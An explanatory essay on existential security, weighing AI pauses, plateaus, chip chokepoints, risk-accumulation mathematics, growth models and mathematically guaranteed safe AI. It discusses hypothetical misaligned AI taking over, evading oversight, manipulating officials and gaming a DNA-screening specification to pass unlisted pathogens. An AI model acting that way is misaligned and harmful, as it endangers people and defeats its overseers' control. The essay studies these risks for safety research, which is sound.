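# Existential security: what a pause in AI development would have to lead to

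## What existential security means, and why a pause is not enough

Existential security is a condition in which the risk of an existential catastrophe is low and stays low. The term comes from *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. An existential catastrophe is the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or an inescapable dystopia. Ord puts the probability of such a catastrophe, known as existential risk, at about one in six for the coming century. Very little of that risk comes from natural hazards such as asteroids, and the rest comes from things people make. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), he reasoned that natural hazards must pose a risk below about 1 in 1,000 per century, because humanity has already survived some 2,000 centuries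 of them.

Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Alignment means that an AI system has the goals and restraints its makers or users intend, even when nobody is checking. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, the mathematician Olle Häggström warns that competition is driving the leading companies towards superintelligence, that nobody has a convincing plan for aligning it, and that a misaligned superintelligence could wipe out humanity by diverting the matter and energy people depend on. He thinks there is a real risk of this by the early 2030s, but stresses that he is not predicting it.

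### Low, and staying low

Ord divides reaching security into two tasks. The first is to preserve humanity's potential by getting through the dangers it already faces, and the second is to protect that potential by building norms and institutions that keep later dangers small, including unforeseen ones. He likens preserving to fighting the latest fire, and protecting to making changes so that fire is no longer a serious threat. Neither task requires zero risk, which he considers impossible to reach and possibly harmful to aim for. He does want the risk to keep falling, because even a small constant risk adds up over a long future. *Existential security*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, defines the term more briefly as "a stable state of negligible existential risk".

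Existential security is only the first phase of Ord's plan. The second is the "long reflection", when people work out, without time pressure, which futures are worth having before they try to bring about the best ones. A world dictatorship that could never be overthrown might be extremely stable and kill nobody, but it would be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition because it would leave later generations almost no choice about their future. A secure state, meaning a particular arrangement of technology and institutions proposed as a way to achieve existential security, must therefore prevent catastrophe while leaving most other things open to change.

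The idea of existential security is older than the term. Sagan (1994), in *Pale blue dot*, imagined planetary civilisations that discover science and soon gain world-altering powers. Some set limits on what anyone may do and pass safely through "the time of perils", while others perish. Ord credits Sagan with the picture of power growing fast while wisdom hardly grows at all. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped establish existential risk as a subject, argued that humanity should aim for a sustainable trajectory rather than a sustainable state, and Ord's idea of falling risk is similar. The closest forerunner is an interview that the philosopher Will MacAskill gave to Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*. Looking for a goal that people with very different values could share, MacAskill proposed reducing extinction risk to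 "basically zero" and then having ten billion people spend perhaps 10,000 years working out what is valuable. He used the phrase "existential security" in passing that same year, and Ord's book later established it as a term.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Ord advised against trying to slow technology down. He said that a country that holds back will see others pull ahead, and that the few people who care about the long-term future would mostly annoy those they were trying to persuade. He put his hopes in wisdom, and in particular in institutions that help states escape such collective traps. His advice predates ChatGPT and was about technological progress in general, while proposals to pause AI concern one technology. But his objection that rivals would pull ahead applies to an AI pause too, and anyone who proposes one has to answer it.

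### Three temporary barriers

A temporary barrier is anything that blocks an AI catastrophe for a limited time. The most deliberate kind is a pause, which is an agreed or imposed halt or strict limit on making AI more capable. Häggström argues for a moratorium on the race to superintelligence that would last indefinitely or until someone can guarantee that it is safe to continue. A pause ends when the parties decide to end it, when one of them cheats, or when enough of them believe the others are cheating.

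A plateau is a stall in AI progress that nobody decided on, caused by technical or economic obstacles. For example, developers might run out of human writing to train their models on and find that models learn badly from text that other models produced. Häggström points out that exponential growth curves tend to flatten eventually, though he sees no strong reason to expect AI progress to do so soon. A plateau ends when somebody finds a way around the obstacle, and no government can predict when that will happen.

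A chokepoint is a scarce input whose control limits who can build dangerous AI, and advanced chips are the standard example. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe in *AI Survival Stories* that developers train large models on special chips that are scarce and extremely hard to manufacture, so whoever controls the supply could monitor or restrict their use. This barrier fails when more countries learn to make the chips, or when better algorithms let a developer train the same models with far fewer of them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the third essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, describes the extreme case, a breakthrough that lets anybody turn an old iPhone into a misaligned superintelligence. He says people should not plan too heavily around this scenario, because guarding against it would push them towards coercive and highly centralised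 world government.

Barriers can also work together. Häggström imagines a technical obstacle and a burdensome set of safety rules. Developers could overcome either one by itself, but facing both makes them give up. He also imagines an obstacle that delays superintelligence until 2070, which saves humanity only because researchers use the intervening decades to solve alignment.

### Survival stories that need a barrier to hold

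Cappelen and colleagues offer a way to work out how reliable a barrier has to be. They start from an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe two "survival stories" for each. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers prevent extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research, which amounts to a permanent pause. In the other two stories, extremely powerful AI is built. Under alignment, its goals keep it from destroying humanity, and under oversight, people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

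They treat the stories as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes may or may not line up. To estimate the chance of destruction, one takes the layers in turn and asks how likely each is to fail, supposing that the earlier ones have failed already. If the chances of holding are s₁ to s₄, the chance of destruction is

(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄).

If four layers each have an even chance of holding, the chance that all of them fail is 1 in 16, or about 6 percent. To lower that to 1 percent, each layer would need about a 68 percent chance of holding, even if every earlier layer had failed. Cappelen and colleagues use this structure to put the burden on optimists to name the layer they are relying on.

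Two of their definitions affect how to read the result. They ask whether humanity survives for a few thousand years, and they count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to steer their own lives as failures to survive. They don't count a world where AI holds political power but leaves people a good deal of personal freedom as a failure, though it could be a catastrophe under Ord's definition if it were irreversible.

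The long time frame weakens the plateau stories most. Cappelen and colleagues argue that the danger does not depend on superintelligence, which some defenders of a technical plateau say may not be a coherent idea because intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep rising. Millions of AI systems of roughly human ability could be enough if they were in charge of much of the economy and many weapons. The technical obstacle would also have to prevent terrorists from using AI to destroy humanity, as well as prevent AI from doing so unprompted. More practical objections are that training data will run out, or that planning will not emerge from larger language models and needs a new architecture. The philosophers reply that these objections matter far more for the coming decades than for the coming millennia. That seems right, because a shortage of data or a missing design is the sort of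 problem researchers eventually solve.

A cultural plateau has to be an equilibrium, an arrangement that no party has sufficient reason to leave, and it has to remain one for thousands of years. It is not obvious what such a ban would forbid. A rule that permits present systems and forbids stronger ones draws a fuzzy line. A ban on all machine learning draws a clearer one, and a ban on programming languages a clearer one still, at a cost that rises steeply with each step. Cappelen and colleagues add further difficulties:

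- Decision-makers do not agree that AI threatens humanity's existence.
- Governments and companies expect large gains from more capable systems, and the more daily life depends on AI, the harder it becomes to stop.
- Each developer keeps the rewards of winning the race while everyone shares the risk, so even parties who all think AI too dangerous may fail to agree on a ban.

The philosophers see several ways a ban might still come about. Humanity might decide on one after reflection, as it did with chattel slavery, or AI systems might themselves persuade people to stop. Accidents might also lead to a ban, but they note that small accidents, though likely, would convince few people. An accident large enough to convince nearly everyone is less likely, and one that is too large would leave no survivors. The accident would also have to be clearly the fault of an AI system, and hard for engineers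 to prevent from happening again.

History gives some reason to hope that a ban on AI research could last. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the airship, and accidents at nuclear plants held back the building of reactors. Cappelen and colleagues note that no such lesson has shaped a technology for a thousand years, but this is weak evidence that a ban would fail, since airships and reactors are far too young to have a thousand-year record. The recent history of nuclear power is stronger evidence. Cappelen and colleagues write that the United States has built no nuclear plant from scratch since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. This is true only of new sites, because two new reactors entered service at the existing Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. Aversion to nuclear power stopped most new construction for about three decades, but it did not last for five. A ban on AI research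 might last longer, particularly with a treaty behind it, but if the ban is humanity's only protection, a few decades will not be enough.

Permanence is a problem for the other stories too. Cappelen and colleagues say that if an AI harmlessly left for space, the laboratories would go back to work and build one that stayed. A plateau is more vulnerable, because when it ends humanity may face powerful AI without having prepared any other protection.

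### Waystations and goal states

Carlsmith has a simple model of that preparation. Every developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. Development becomes unsafe when the frontier moves outside the range. What he calls safety progress widens the range, risk evaluation measures where the frontier and the range lie, and capability restraint holds the frontier back. He compares the situation to exploring a dark cave coated in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. Explorers who stand still are safe, but they get no further until they have melted the slime away with a lamp.

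A pause is capability restraint. It holds the frontier in place, but the safety range doesn't widen unless someone uses the time to widen it. Carlsmith therefore classes a global pause as a waystation, an intermediate milestone worth aiming for. His other examples include AI systems that do alignment research and a new ability to formally verify that AI systems are safe. Reaching a waystation doesn't settle what to do next, though a good one makes it clear why the remaining steps are easier.

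Carlsmith describes two goal states. "Victory" means that humanity avoids losing control to AI and gains the main benefits of superintelligence. "Costly non-failure" means that humanity avoids losing control but gives up some of those benefits. He prefers victory but would accept costly non-failure if necessary. A permanent ban would be a costly non-failure. It is less clear whether it would also satisfy Ord, who asks for humanity's potential to survive intact, because people disagree about how much of that potential depends on superintelligence.

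Some people use a weaker standard. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay proposes the word "endgame" for a condition where AI poses almost no existential risk, either permanently or for as long as people need to plan carefully what comes next. A pause could meet this standard if it was very reliable and lasted as long as the planning took. It is hard to say how long that would be. MacAskill's reflection would take 10,000 years, and Cappelen and colleagues already doubt that a ban would hold over a shorter period. A pause for a few decades of planning would be much less demanding, but people would need a plan they could carry out when it ended.

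### Four candidates

Four arrangements have serious advocates as forms of existential security. The first is verified alignment, in which developers show that powerful AI has the goals and restraints it should, with evidence or proof strong enough to convince parties who do not trust each other. David Dalrymple, Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio have promoted a version based on mathematical guarantees. The second is lasting international institutions that prevent anyone from building dangerous AI for as long as the danger remains. The best-known case for something similar is Bostrom's argument for stronger states with global reach and surveillance, which *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* criticises for what it would do to political liberty and technological progress. The third is a world in which defensive technology advances faster than the means of attack, so that safety does not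 depend on a central authority. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, champions this approach. The fourth is oversight of AI by people with biologically or computationally enhanced abilities. Carlsmith understands the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group long concerned with misaligned AI, to favour a global pause followed by the development of such people.

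## What makes a low risk stay low

Ord defines existential security as a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. Simple mathematics shows why keeping the risk low is much harder than lowering it once.

### Adding up the hazard

The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens at time t, given that none has happened yet. The area under the curve of h up to some date T is the total hazard to that date, and the chance that humanity survives until then is

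S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt).

The exponential comes from multiplying the chances of surviving each period. A civilisation that runs a 1 percent risk every year survives two years with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and over many small steps the product approaches e raised to minus the sum of the risks. Gan (2026) gives an example for AI in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. If the hazard is 0.01 a month for a year, the total is 0.12, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because each month's risk applies only if the civilisation has survived the earlier months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested 1 percent a month as a cap on the existential risk that each leading AI company may run. Hazards from separate companies also add up, so five companies at the cap would together run a risk of about 45 percent in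 a year.

Existential security has no end date, so T can be as large as we like. The chance of survival stays above zero only if the total hazard over all future time is finite. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) therefore conclude that humanity can escape catastrophe only if the world is on course to keep getting safer. The table applies the formula to four hazard curves, with numbers invented for illustration.

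| Hazard rate | Survival to year 1,000 | Survival to year 10,000 | Survival for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year, constant | 37% | 0.005% | 0% |
| 1% a year, halving every 50 years | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| 1% a year, halving every 10 years | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| 1% / (1 + t/100) a year | 9% | 1% | 0% |

The hazard in the last curve falls too slowly for humanity to survive for ever, although its yearly decline would look reassuring to anyone living under it. After 1,000 years the hazard is about 0.09 percent, an eleventh of what it was at the start, but each tenfold stretch of time adds about as much hazard as the one before, so the total grows without limit. If we square the denominator, the total hazard comes to exactly 1 and humanity has a 37 percent chance of surviving for ever. In general, catastrophe is certain in the end if the hazard shrinks in proportion to 1/t or more slowly, but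 not if it shrinks in proportion to 1/t².

The risk therefore has to fall fast enough, not merely fall, as it does in Ord's example in *The Precipice*. At a constant risk of 1 percent a century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead started at 1 percent and shrank by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be better than 90 percent.

Nobody literally needs humanity to survive for ever, since natural hazards would end it eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the risk from these hazards is less than 1 in 870,000 a year. Over a limited period, a constant hazard can be acceptable if it is small enough. For example, a hazard of 0.001 percent a year leaves a 95 percent chance of surviving 5,000 years, roughly the span that Cappelen and colleagues consider. But one would then have to explain why the hazard would stay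 constant for that long, which is about as difficult as explaining why it would fall.

### Failure and repair

Many catastrophes happen only if a safeguard fails and nobody repairs it in time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system of inspections has a 2 percent chance of failing each year, and that 5 percent of failures are not repaired in time. The hazard is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent a year. A system that failed a tenth as often would have the same hazard if half of its failures were not repaired in time.

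Halving the share of failures that go unrepaired lowers the hazard as much as halving the number of failures. To repair a failure, someone has to notice it, have the means to fix it and act before the damage becomes irreversible. If a misaligned superintelligence escaped, there might be no time for repair, and a secure state would then depend almost wholly on preventing the escape.

### Five tests of stability

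For the hazard to stay low, neither the rate of failure nor the share of failures left unrepaired can rise over the centuries. There are five obvious ways one of them could rise, and each gives a test for any proposed secure state. The numbers are again only illustrations.

- Does the state survive a change of leaders? A country that changes its leader every eight years will have about 62 of them in five centuries. If each has a 1 percent chance of dismantling the safeguard, it has only slightly better than an even chance of lasting that long.
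- Does it survive cheaper technology? Suppose ten groups can build something catastrophic, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in any year. The hazard is 0.01 percent a year. If falling costs double the number of groups every 20 years, there will be about 10,000 of them after two centuries, and the hazard will be about 10 percent a year.
- Does it survive a determined defector? Accidents strike at random, but a cheat looks for the weakest point and the moment when repair is slowest. A record of accidents can therefore make a safeguard look more reliable than it is.
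- Does it survive slow internal decay? A safeguard with a 2 percent chance of failing each year fails about once in 50 years. In between, inspectors can lose their funding, skills and independence without anyone noticing. If the share of failures left unrepaired rises from 5 to 50 percent, the hazard rises tenfold while the number of failures stays the same.
- Does it survive an unforeseen shock? A discovery, a war or an economic collapse may create a danger that the designers never considered, or disable the people who were supposed to make repairs.

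*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) explains why cheaper technology, defectors and shocks deserve particular attention. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues that a deeper understanding of nature leads to more powerful technology, which gives individuals and small groups more destructive capacity. He asks whether science will one day produce "recipes for ruin", simple and inexpensive instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He knows of none today. But the doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo tried in the 1980s and 1990s to obtain weapons that could kill nearly everyone, and Nielsen thinks such a project would probably be much easier now.

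Nielsen also shows how hard it is to predict such discoveries. William Leahy, a senior American admiral who had taught physics and chemistry, said during the Second World War that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen thinks this was reasonable for anyone who didn't know the relevant physics, since the bomb works by bringing together two inert lumps of material, each small enough for one person to carry. Nielsen believes that people will probably discover recipes for ruin under present institutions, but he admits that this belief rests on intuition, and other technical experts do not share it. Even so, a secure state has to last through centuries of discoveries, so its designers cannot plan only for the dangers they can already describe.

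### Thorstad's doubts about a time of perils

A state that passed these tests would end what Sagan called the time of perils. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that people have given surprisingly weak reasons for expecting it to end. He mainly disputes the claim that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value. He thinks this claim is hard to make for those he calls pessimists, who believe the present risk is very high.

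Thorstad starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century has the same value v and the same risk r of human extinction, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1 percent, it is worth nearly a thousand. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f adds fv, however high r is, because the people saved still face the original risk in the next century. Even reducing the risk in every century by 90 percent, starting from 20 percent, would add only 45 centuries of value.

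The result changes if the danger is temporary. Thorstad supposes that the risk is 20 percent a century for some number of centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level, and calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth. If the peril lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01 percent a century, the cut is worth about 160 centuries. If the later risk is 1 percent a century, the cut is worth only 1.6 centuries. If the peril lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth a tenth of a century under either later risk, because humanity would almost certainly die before reaching safety.

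Pessimists about existential risk who claim that reducing it has astronomical value therefore need the risk to fall steeply, soon and permanently. In the most favourable of these cases, it falls two-thousandfold within two centuries, to about 1 in a million a year. That is close to the upper limit on the risk from natural hazards cited by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, so humanity would have to make its own technology about as safe as its natural environment. Such a fall amounts to existential security, and the reasons for expecting it matter whether or not Thorstad's argument about value is right.

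He sees a tension in the pessimists' position. They believe risk is high because new technology is so destructive, but future technology will be more powerful still, which suggests that risk will rise. For risk to fall instead, something must reverse this trend, and he considers whether growing wisdom, growing wealth or the settlement of space could do so.

Sagan and Ord appeal to wisdom, but Thorstad replies that neither says much about what it consists of or why it should grow so quickly. He grants that humanity might become more united or more patient, but doubts that this would be enough. If a country with 5 percent of the world's people merged into a world government, its government would have only twenty times as many people to protect. Voters might also reject a government that was much more patient than they were. Space settlement would protect people against asteroids and volcanoes,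 but these contribute little to the risk. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence in control of all life on Earth would be defeated by "a few stubborn Martian colonists".

These replies assign the burden of proof correctly, but they mostly concern existing trends and institutions. They do not show that people could never build a lasting institution to keep risk low. Thorstad also leaves out the argument that AI might end the time of perils by placing civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper.

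He posted an earlier version of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, and readers offered two replies. One was that engineers routinely make failures thousands of times less likely, in computers and aircraft for instance, so a similar fall in existential risk should not seem far-fetched. The comparison is some reason to think a risk can fall that far, but engineers usually achieve such reductions by studying earlier failures, and nobody will be around to study an existential catastrophe.

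The other reply was about how surprising a time of perils should seem before looking at the details. Humanity's long survival shows that the risk cannot always have been high. If it is high now, it will either stay high or fall again, and the commenter saw no reason to think it much more likely to stay high. Another reader answered that a risk that keeps rising, or that swings slowly up and down, would fit the past equally well, and that Thorstad doubted only a short peril followed by very low risk. The commenter admitted overlooking the swings, but still thought that such general reasoning could not justify overwhelming confidence against a time of perils. The reader saw little value in weighing the possibilities without looking closely at technology, because technology drives the risk.

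### Growth and spending on safety

Of the things that might keep a low risk low, wealth has the most detailed model behind it. Aschenbrenner proposed the first version in 2020, and he and Trammell have since rebuilt it. They named its main result an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after a pattern some economists claim to find in pollution, which rises as poor countries industrialise and falls once people are rich enough to pay for cleaner air.

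In the 2024 version, technology has a level A that grows at a steady rate g and sets how much people could consume. They actually consume a share x of it and give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but dangerous production. The hazard rate is

h = c · A^α · x^β,

where c is a constant, α is positive, and β is greater than both α and 1. Because α is positive, better technology raises the hazard if the share x does not change. Because β is greater than α, people can always lower the hazard by holding their consumption where it is and putting all further growth into safety.

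A planner chooses x at each moment to best balance consumption and survival. While people are poor, they value extra consumption highly compared with the future they might lose, so the planner gives up no consumption for safety and the hazard rises with technology. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, until the planner starts to give up consumption for safety and x falls from then on.

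Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. If γ is greater than 1, the hazard eventually falls by a constant percentage each year, so the total hazard over all time is finite and humanity may survive indefinitely. If γ equals 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow. If γ is less than 1, the hazard levels off above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat 1.5 as a central estimate from the economic literature. With that value and growth of 2 percent a year, the hazard in their simulation starts at about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. They chose the date of the peak to make the illustration clear, so the 65 percent is not a forecast.

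Their formulas also show how much consumption people would give up for this safety. With the simulation's values, the hazard eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year, which halves it about every 170 years. The share of potential consumption that people enjoy falls by 1.2 percent a year, which halves it about every 58 years. People still become richer by 0.8 percent a year, but after a few centuries they are giving up most of what they could consume. No society has sustained anything like this, but *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that the data seem consistent with the general prediction of such models that societies put more weight on safety as they grow richer.

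Thorstad calls the economic argument one of the best for a time of perils, but he raised three objections to Aschenbrenner's first version:

- It made consumption the source of danger, while pessimists worry mainly about technology such as AI and synthetic biology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since made the hazard depend on the level of technology, and they consider the new model robust to Thorstad's criticism.
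- Safety technology can itself be dangerous. A device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. In the new model this is a challenge to the assumption that β is greater than α. If it is false, no amount of safety spending can prevent a catastrophe without driving consumption towards zero.
- Real societies do not choose the best policy. Safety is a global public good, so each country would rather let others pay for it, and elections reward quick results. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their result, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that present policy is far from the best available.

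The third objection is the most serious. The model has one planner whose preferences never change and whose decisions everybody obeys, so it leaves out leaders who abandon the policy and defectors who ignore it. It explains why a rich society would want to pay for safety, but people would still have to build the institutions that make everyone pay. In the first version of the paper, Aschenbrenner also warned that if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly, it may be impossible to prevent an eventual catastrophe.

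### Why standing still is not safe

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider what happens if all technological progress stops for ever. If the danger comes from technologies that already exist, which they call state risk, the yearly risk stays constant and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Returning permanently to the technology of 1924 would not prevent this, even though the yearly risk may have been much lower then. Humanity would have to live through the dangers of the last century again, and with enough repetitions one of them would prove fatal.

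A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum post about the model, objected that stagnation might be better if risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high. Stagnation can be better over a limited period. At a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of survival stays above 65 percent for about 430 years. After that it keeps falling, while the growing society in the simulation keeps its 65 percent chance forever. So the objection may be right for people who care about the next few generations, but it fails if the goal is existential security.

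If the danger instead comes from developing new technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk, the safest course is to stop permanently. Slowing down may make no difference, because if each new technology carries a fixed risk, developing it later only postpones that risk. They stress that their results concern technological progress as a whole, and that holding back dangerous technologies while advancing protective ones may do more for safety than changing the pace of all technology. In the summary of a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

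AI carries both kinds of risk. Gan explains that a pause removes the danger of training stronger models for as long as it lasts, but the models already in use remain dangerous. He also uses an illustrative estimate by the AI Futures Project of a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI during 18 months of full-speed development. This corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.39, more than three times the total of 0.43 over the whole future in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. If the danger from AI is anywhere near that large, humanity cannot wait to become more cautious as it grows richer.

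## Verified alignment

The most direct way to reduce a hazard of that size is to make the AI systems themselves safe. To do this, verified alignment would have to cover both the current system and its successors, which will be more capable than anything researchers can study now. The evidence would also have to convince rival governments and companies that have their own reasons to keep racing.

### How much alignment is enough

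In the first essay of his series, Carlsmith sets a fairly modest standard. He wants to avoid "loss of control", in which AI systems seeking power in ways neither their designers nor their users intended become the dominant actors on Earth, with people sidelined or dead. People have solved the alignment problem, in his sense, if they have avoided loss of control, built superintelligent agents, and can safely use those agents' main abilities. He also allows for "handling" the problem, where people build such agents but can trust them with only a few tasks, such as mathematical research, and for "avoiding" it by never building them.

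Carlsmith names several stricter standards but does not adopt them. Safety at all scales would mean knowing how to safely build even the most powerful AI physically possible. Fully competitive safety would mean that a developer could take the necessary precautions and still keep pace with a reckless one. Permanent safety would mean that loss of control never happens, and Carlsmith thinks that aiming for it is a way to "grip too hard" on the future. He would rather have the first safe superintelligence help with the next one. If it tried its hardest and could not find a safe way to go further, he says, people would not have found one without it.

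That is sensible advice for the first few years, but existential security requires something close to the permanent safety he sets aside. His standard also doesn't require a developer to convince anyone else that its system is aligned. Even if the developer is right, rivals who can't tell would have as much reason to race as before.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious proposal for convincing them. They want developers of dangerous systems to provide a mathematical guarantee of safety, because they do not think testing can give enough confidence. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got round its precautions within a day. Better theory has made bridges safer. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, while modern ones fail at a rate below 0.4 percent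 a decade.

Tests can also produce numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is generous, because a car that fails once every million miles on average has a 37 percent chance of passing such a test. It would take about three million miles without an intervention to be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher. By the same rule, showing that an AI system has a yearly hazard below 1 in a million would take three million years of operation without a catastrophe. Running many copies at once would shorten the wait, but the result would hold only if the system and its surroundings stayed the same.

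A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI itself:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, including how uncertain those effects are.
- A safety specification states in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade possible world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety they would provide. World models run from a black-box simulator learned from data, through causal models that experts have audited, to models derived from the laws of physics. Specifications run from the intuitions of a panel of judges to a complete account of what people might want. Verifiers run from informal testing to short proofs that a person can read. An upper limit on the probability of harm can be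 enough, so the guarantee need not be absolute.

The AI can remain a black box as long as the verifier can show that the AI's output is safe. The approach also suits parties who distrust each other, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check a very long proof. A rival government could write its own checker and run it on the proof without understanding how the AI works or trusting the developer.

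### A small example

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest screening synthetic DNA as one use, and they expect machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens to be among the easiest applications. A supplier might use an AI to design DNA sequences for laboratories and its own machines to make them. It could start with a narrow rule that no machine may produce a sequence containing any 50-letter stretch from a list of known pathogens. This specification is exact, and the world model has to cover little more than the software and the orders it can receive. A verifier could prove that, for every possible order, the software compares each 50-letter stretch with the list and refuses the order if it finds a match.

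The supplier really wants never to ship anything that helps to cause an epidemic, which is much harder to guarantee. The first problem is specifying that goal. Nobody has a formula for "helps to cause an epidemic", so the supplier has to use the list instead. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable when somebody optimises for it. An AI rewarded for filling orders might design a new pathogen that isn't on the list, or send a customer several permitted fragments to join together. The supplier could refuse everything that nobody has shown to be harmless, but it would then turn away most useful research.

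To judge an unfamiliar sequence, the supplier needs a world model that relates molecules to disease. Perfect physics would not supply it, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells. Dalrymple and colleagues give a rule for allowing for mistakes. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system proven safe according to the model will be safe for n steps with a probability of at least

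(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose, for illustration, that ε is 1 in 100,000 for each order. The guarantee then gives 90 percent assurance over 10,000 orders, 37 percent over 100,000, and almost none over a million. For 99 percent assurance over a million orders, ε would have to be about 1 in 100 million. The value of ε would also be hard to estimate from the model's record on ordinary orders, because an AI that searches through vast numbers of sequences may favour the ones the model gets wrong.

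The verifier's proof covers only the program, and attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical hardware underneath. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists serious problems in scaling verification to large systems. It adds that formal verification often cannot deal with properties that depend on meaning, since these can rarely be stated mathematically. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that for any sound verification system, some cases contain too much information to verify, however much computing power the system has. Developers could choose to build only systems that a verifier can handle, but those systems would have to compete with others that nobody can verify.

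### The dispute over the physical world

Critics focus on the world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Andrew Dickson, who points out that any proof applies only to a simplified picture of the world. He gives the example of the lander that set the Perseverance rover down on Mars. Engineers could guarantee that its onboard software was free of certain errors, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

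A model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees may still be true, and that may be all a safety proof requires. Engineers can also watch for observations that contradict the model and switch to a simpler, more cautious controller when they find any. In one such design, the verifier repeatedly proves, as the system runs, that the cautious controller could still recover the situation over the next couple of steps, so it does not have to prove that the advanced AI will always behave safely.

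These are established engineering methods, and they work well where a safe fallback exists, as it does for a power grid. It is less clear what the fallback would be after an AI has persuaded an official to do something disastrous. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could produce a sound model of human psychology, or a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to list ways people might behave and require safety under all of them. But a list broad enough to be sound would probably include bad reactions to almost anything the AI tells people, so the verifier would approve very little. Another critic calls it "risible" to claim that such approximations can be both sound and informative.

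Some people claim that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI could take over only if it could carry out elaborate plans reliably, which would require it to predict the world well. So if AI can be that dangerous, they argue, good enough models must be possible. But this doesn't show that a model good enough for a safety proof is possible, because an AI trying to take over has to predict only the events along the path it chooses, while a safety proof has to cover every path the AI might take. People might also be unable to audit the AI's own model.

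The main attempt to put these ideas into practice has become less ambitious. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, began the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under Dalrymple. It was meant to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA cancelled a planned team to develop specialised AI for the programme because, as Dalrymple explained in the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities.

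In *Safeguarded AI*, the new director, Ammann, sets out the revised plan of May 2026, which moves the £18 million meant for that work to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in 2027, although ARIA was still inviting proposals for applications on its *Safeguarded AI* page in the autumn of 2026. Dalrymple told the *Guardian* that a complete guarantee of reliability might not arrive in time and that controlling and reducing the harm was the more realistic course, according to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026).

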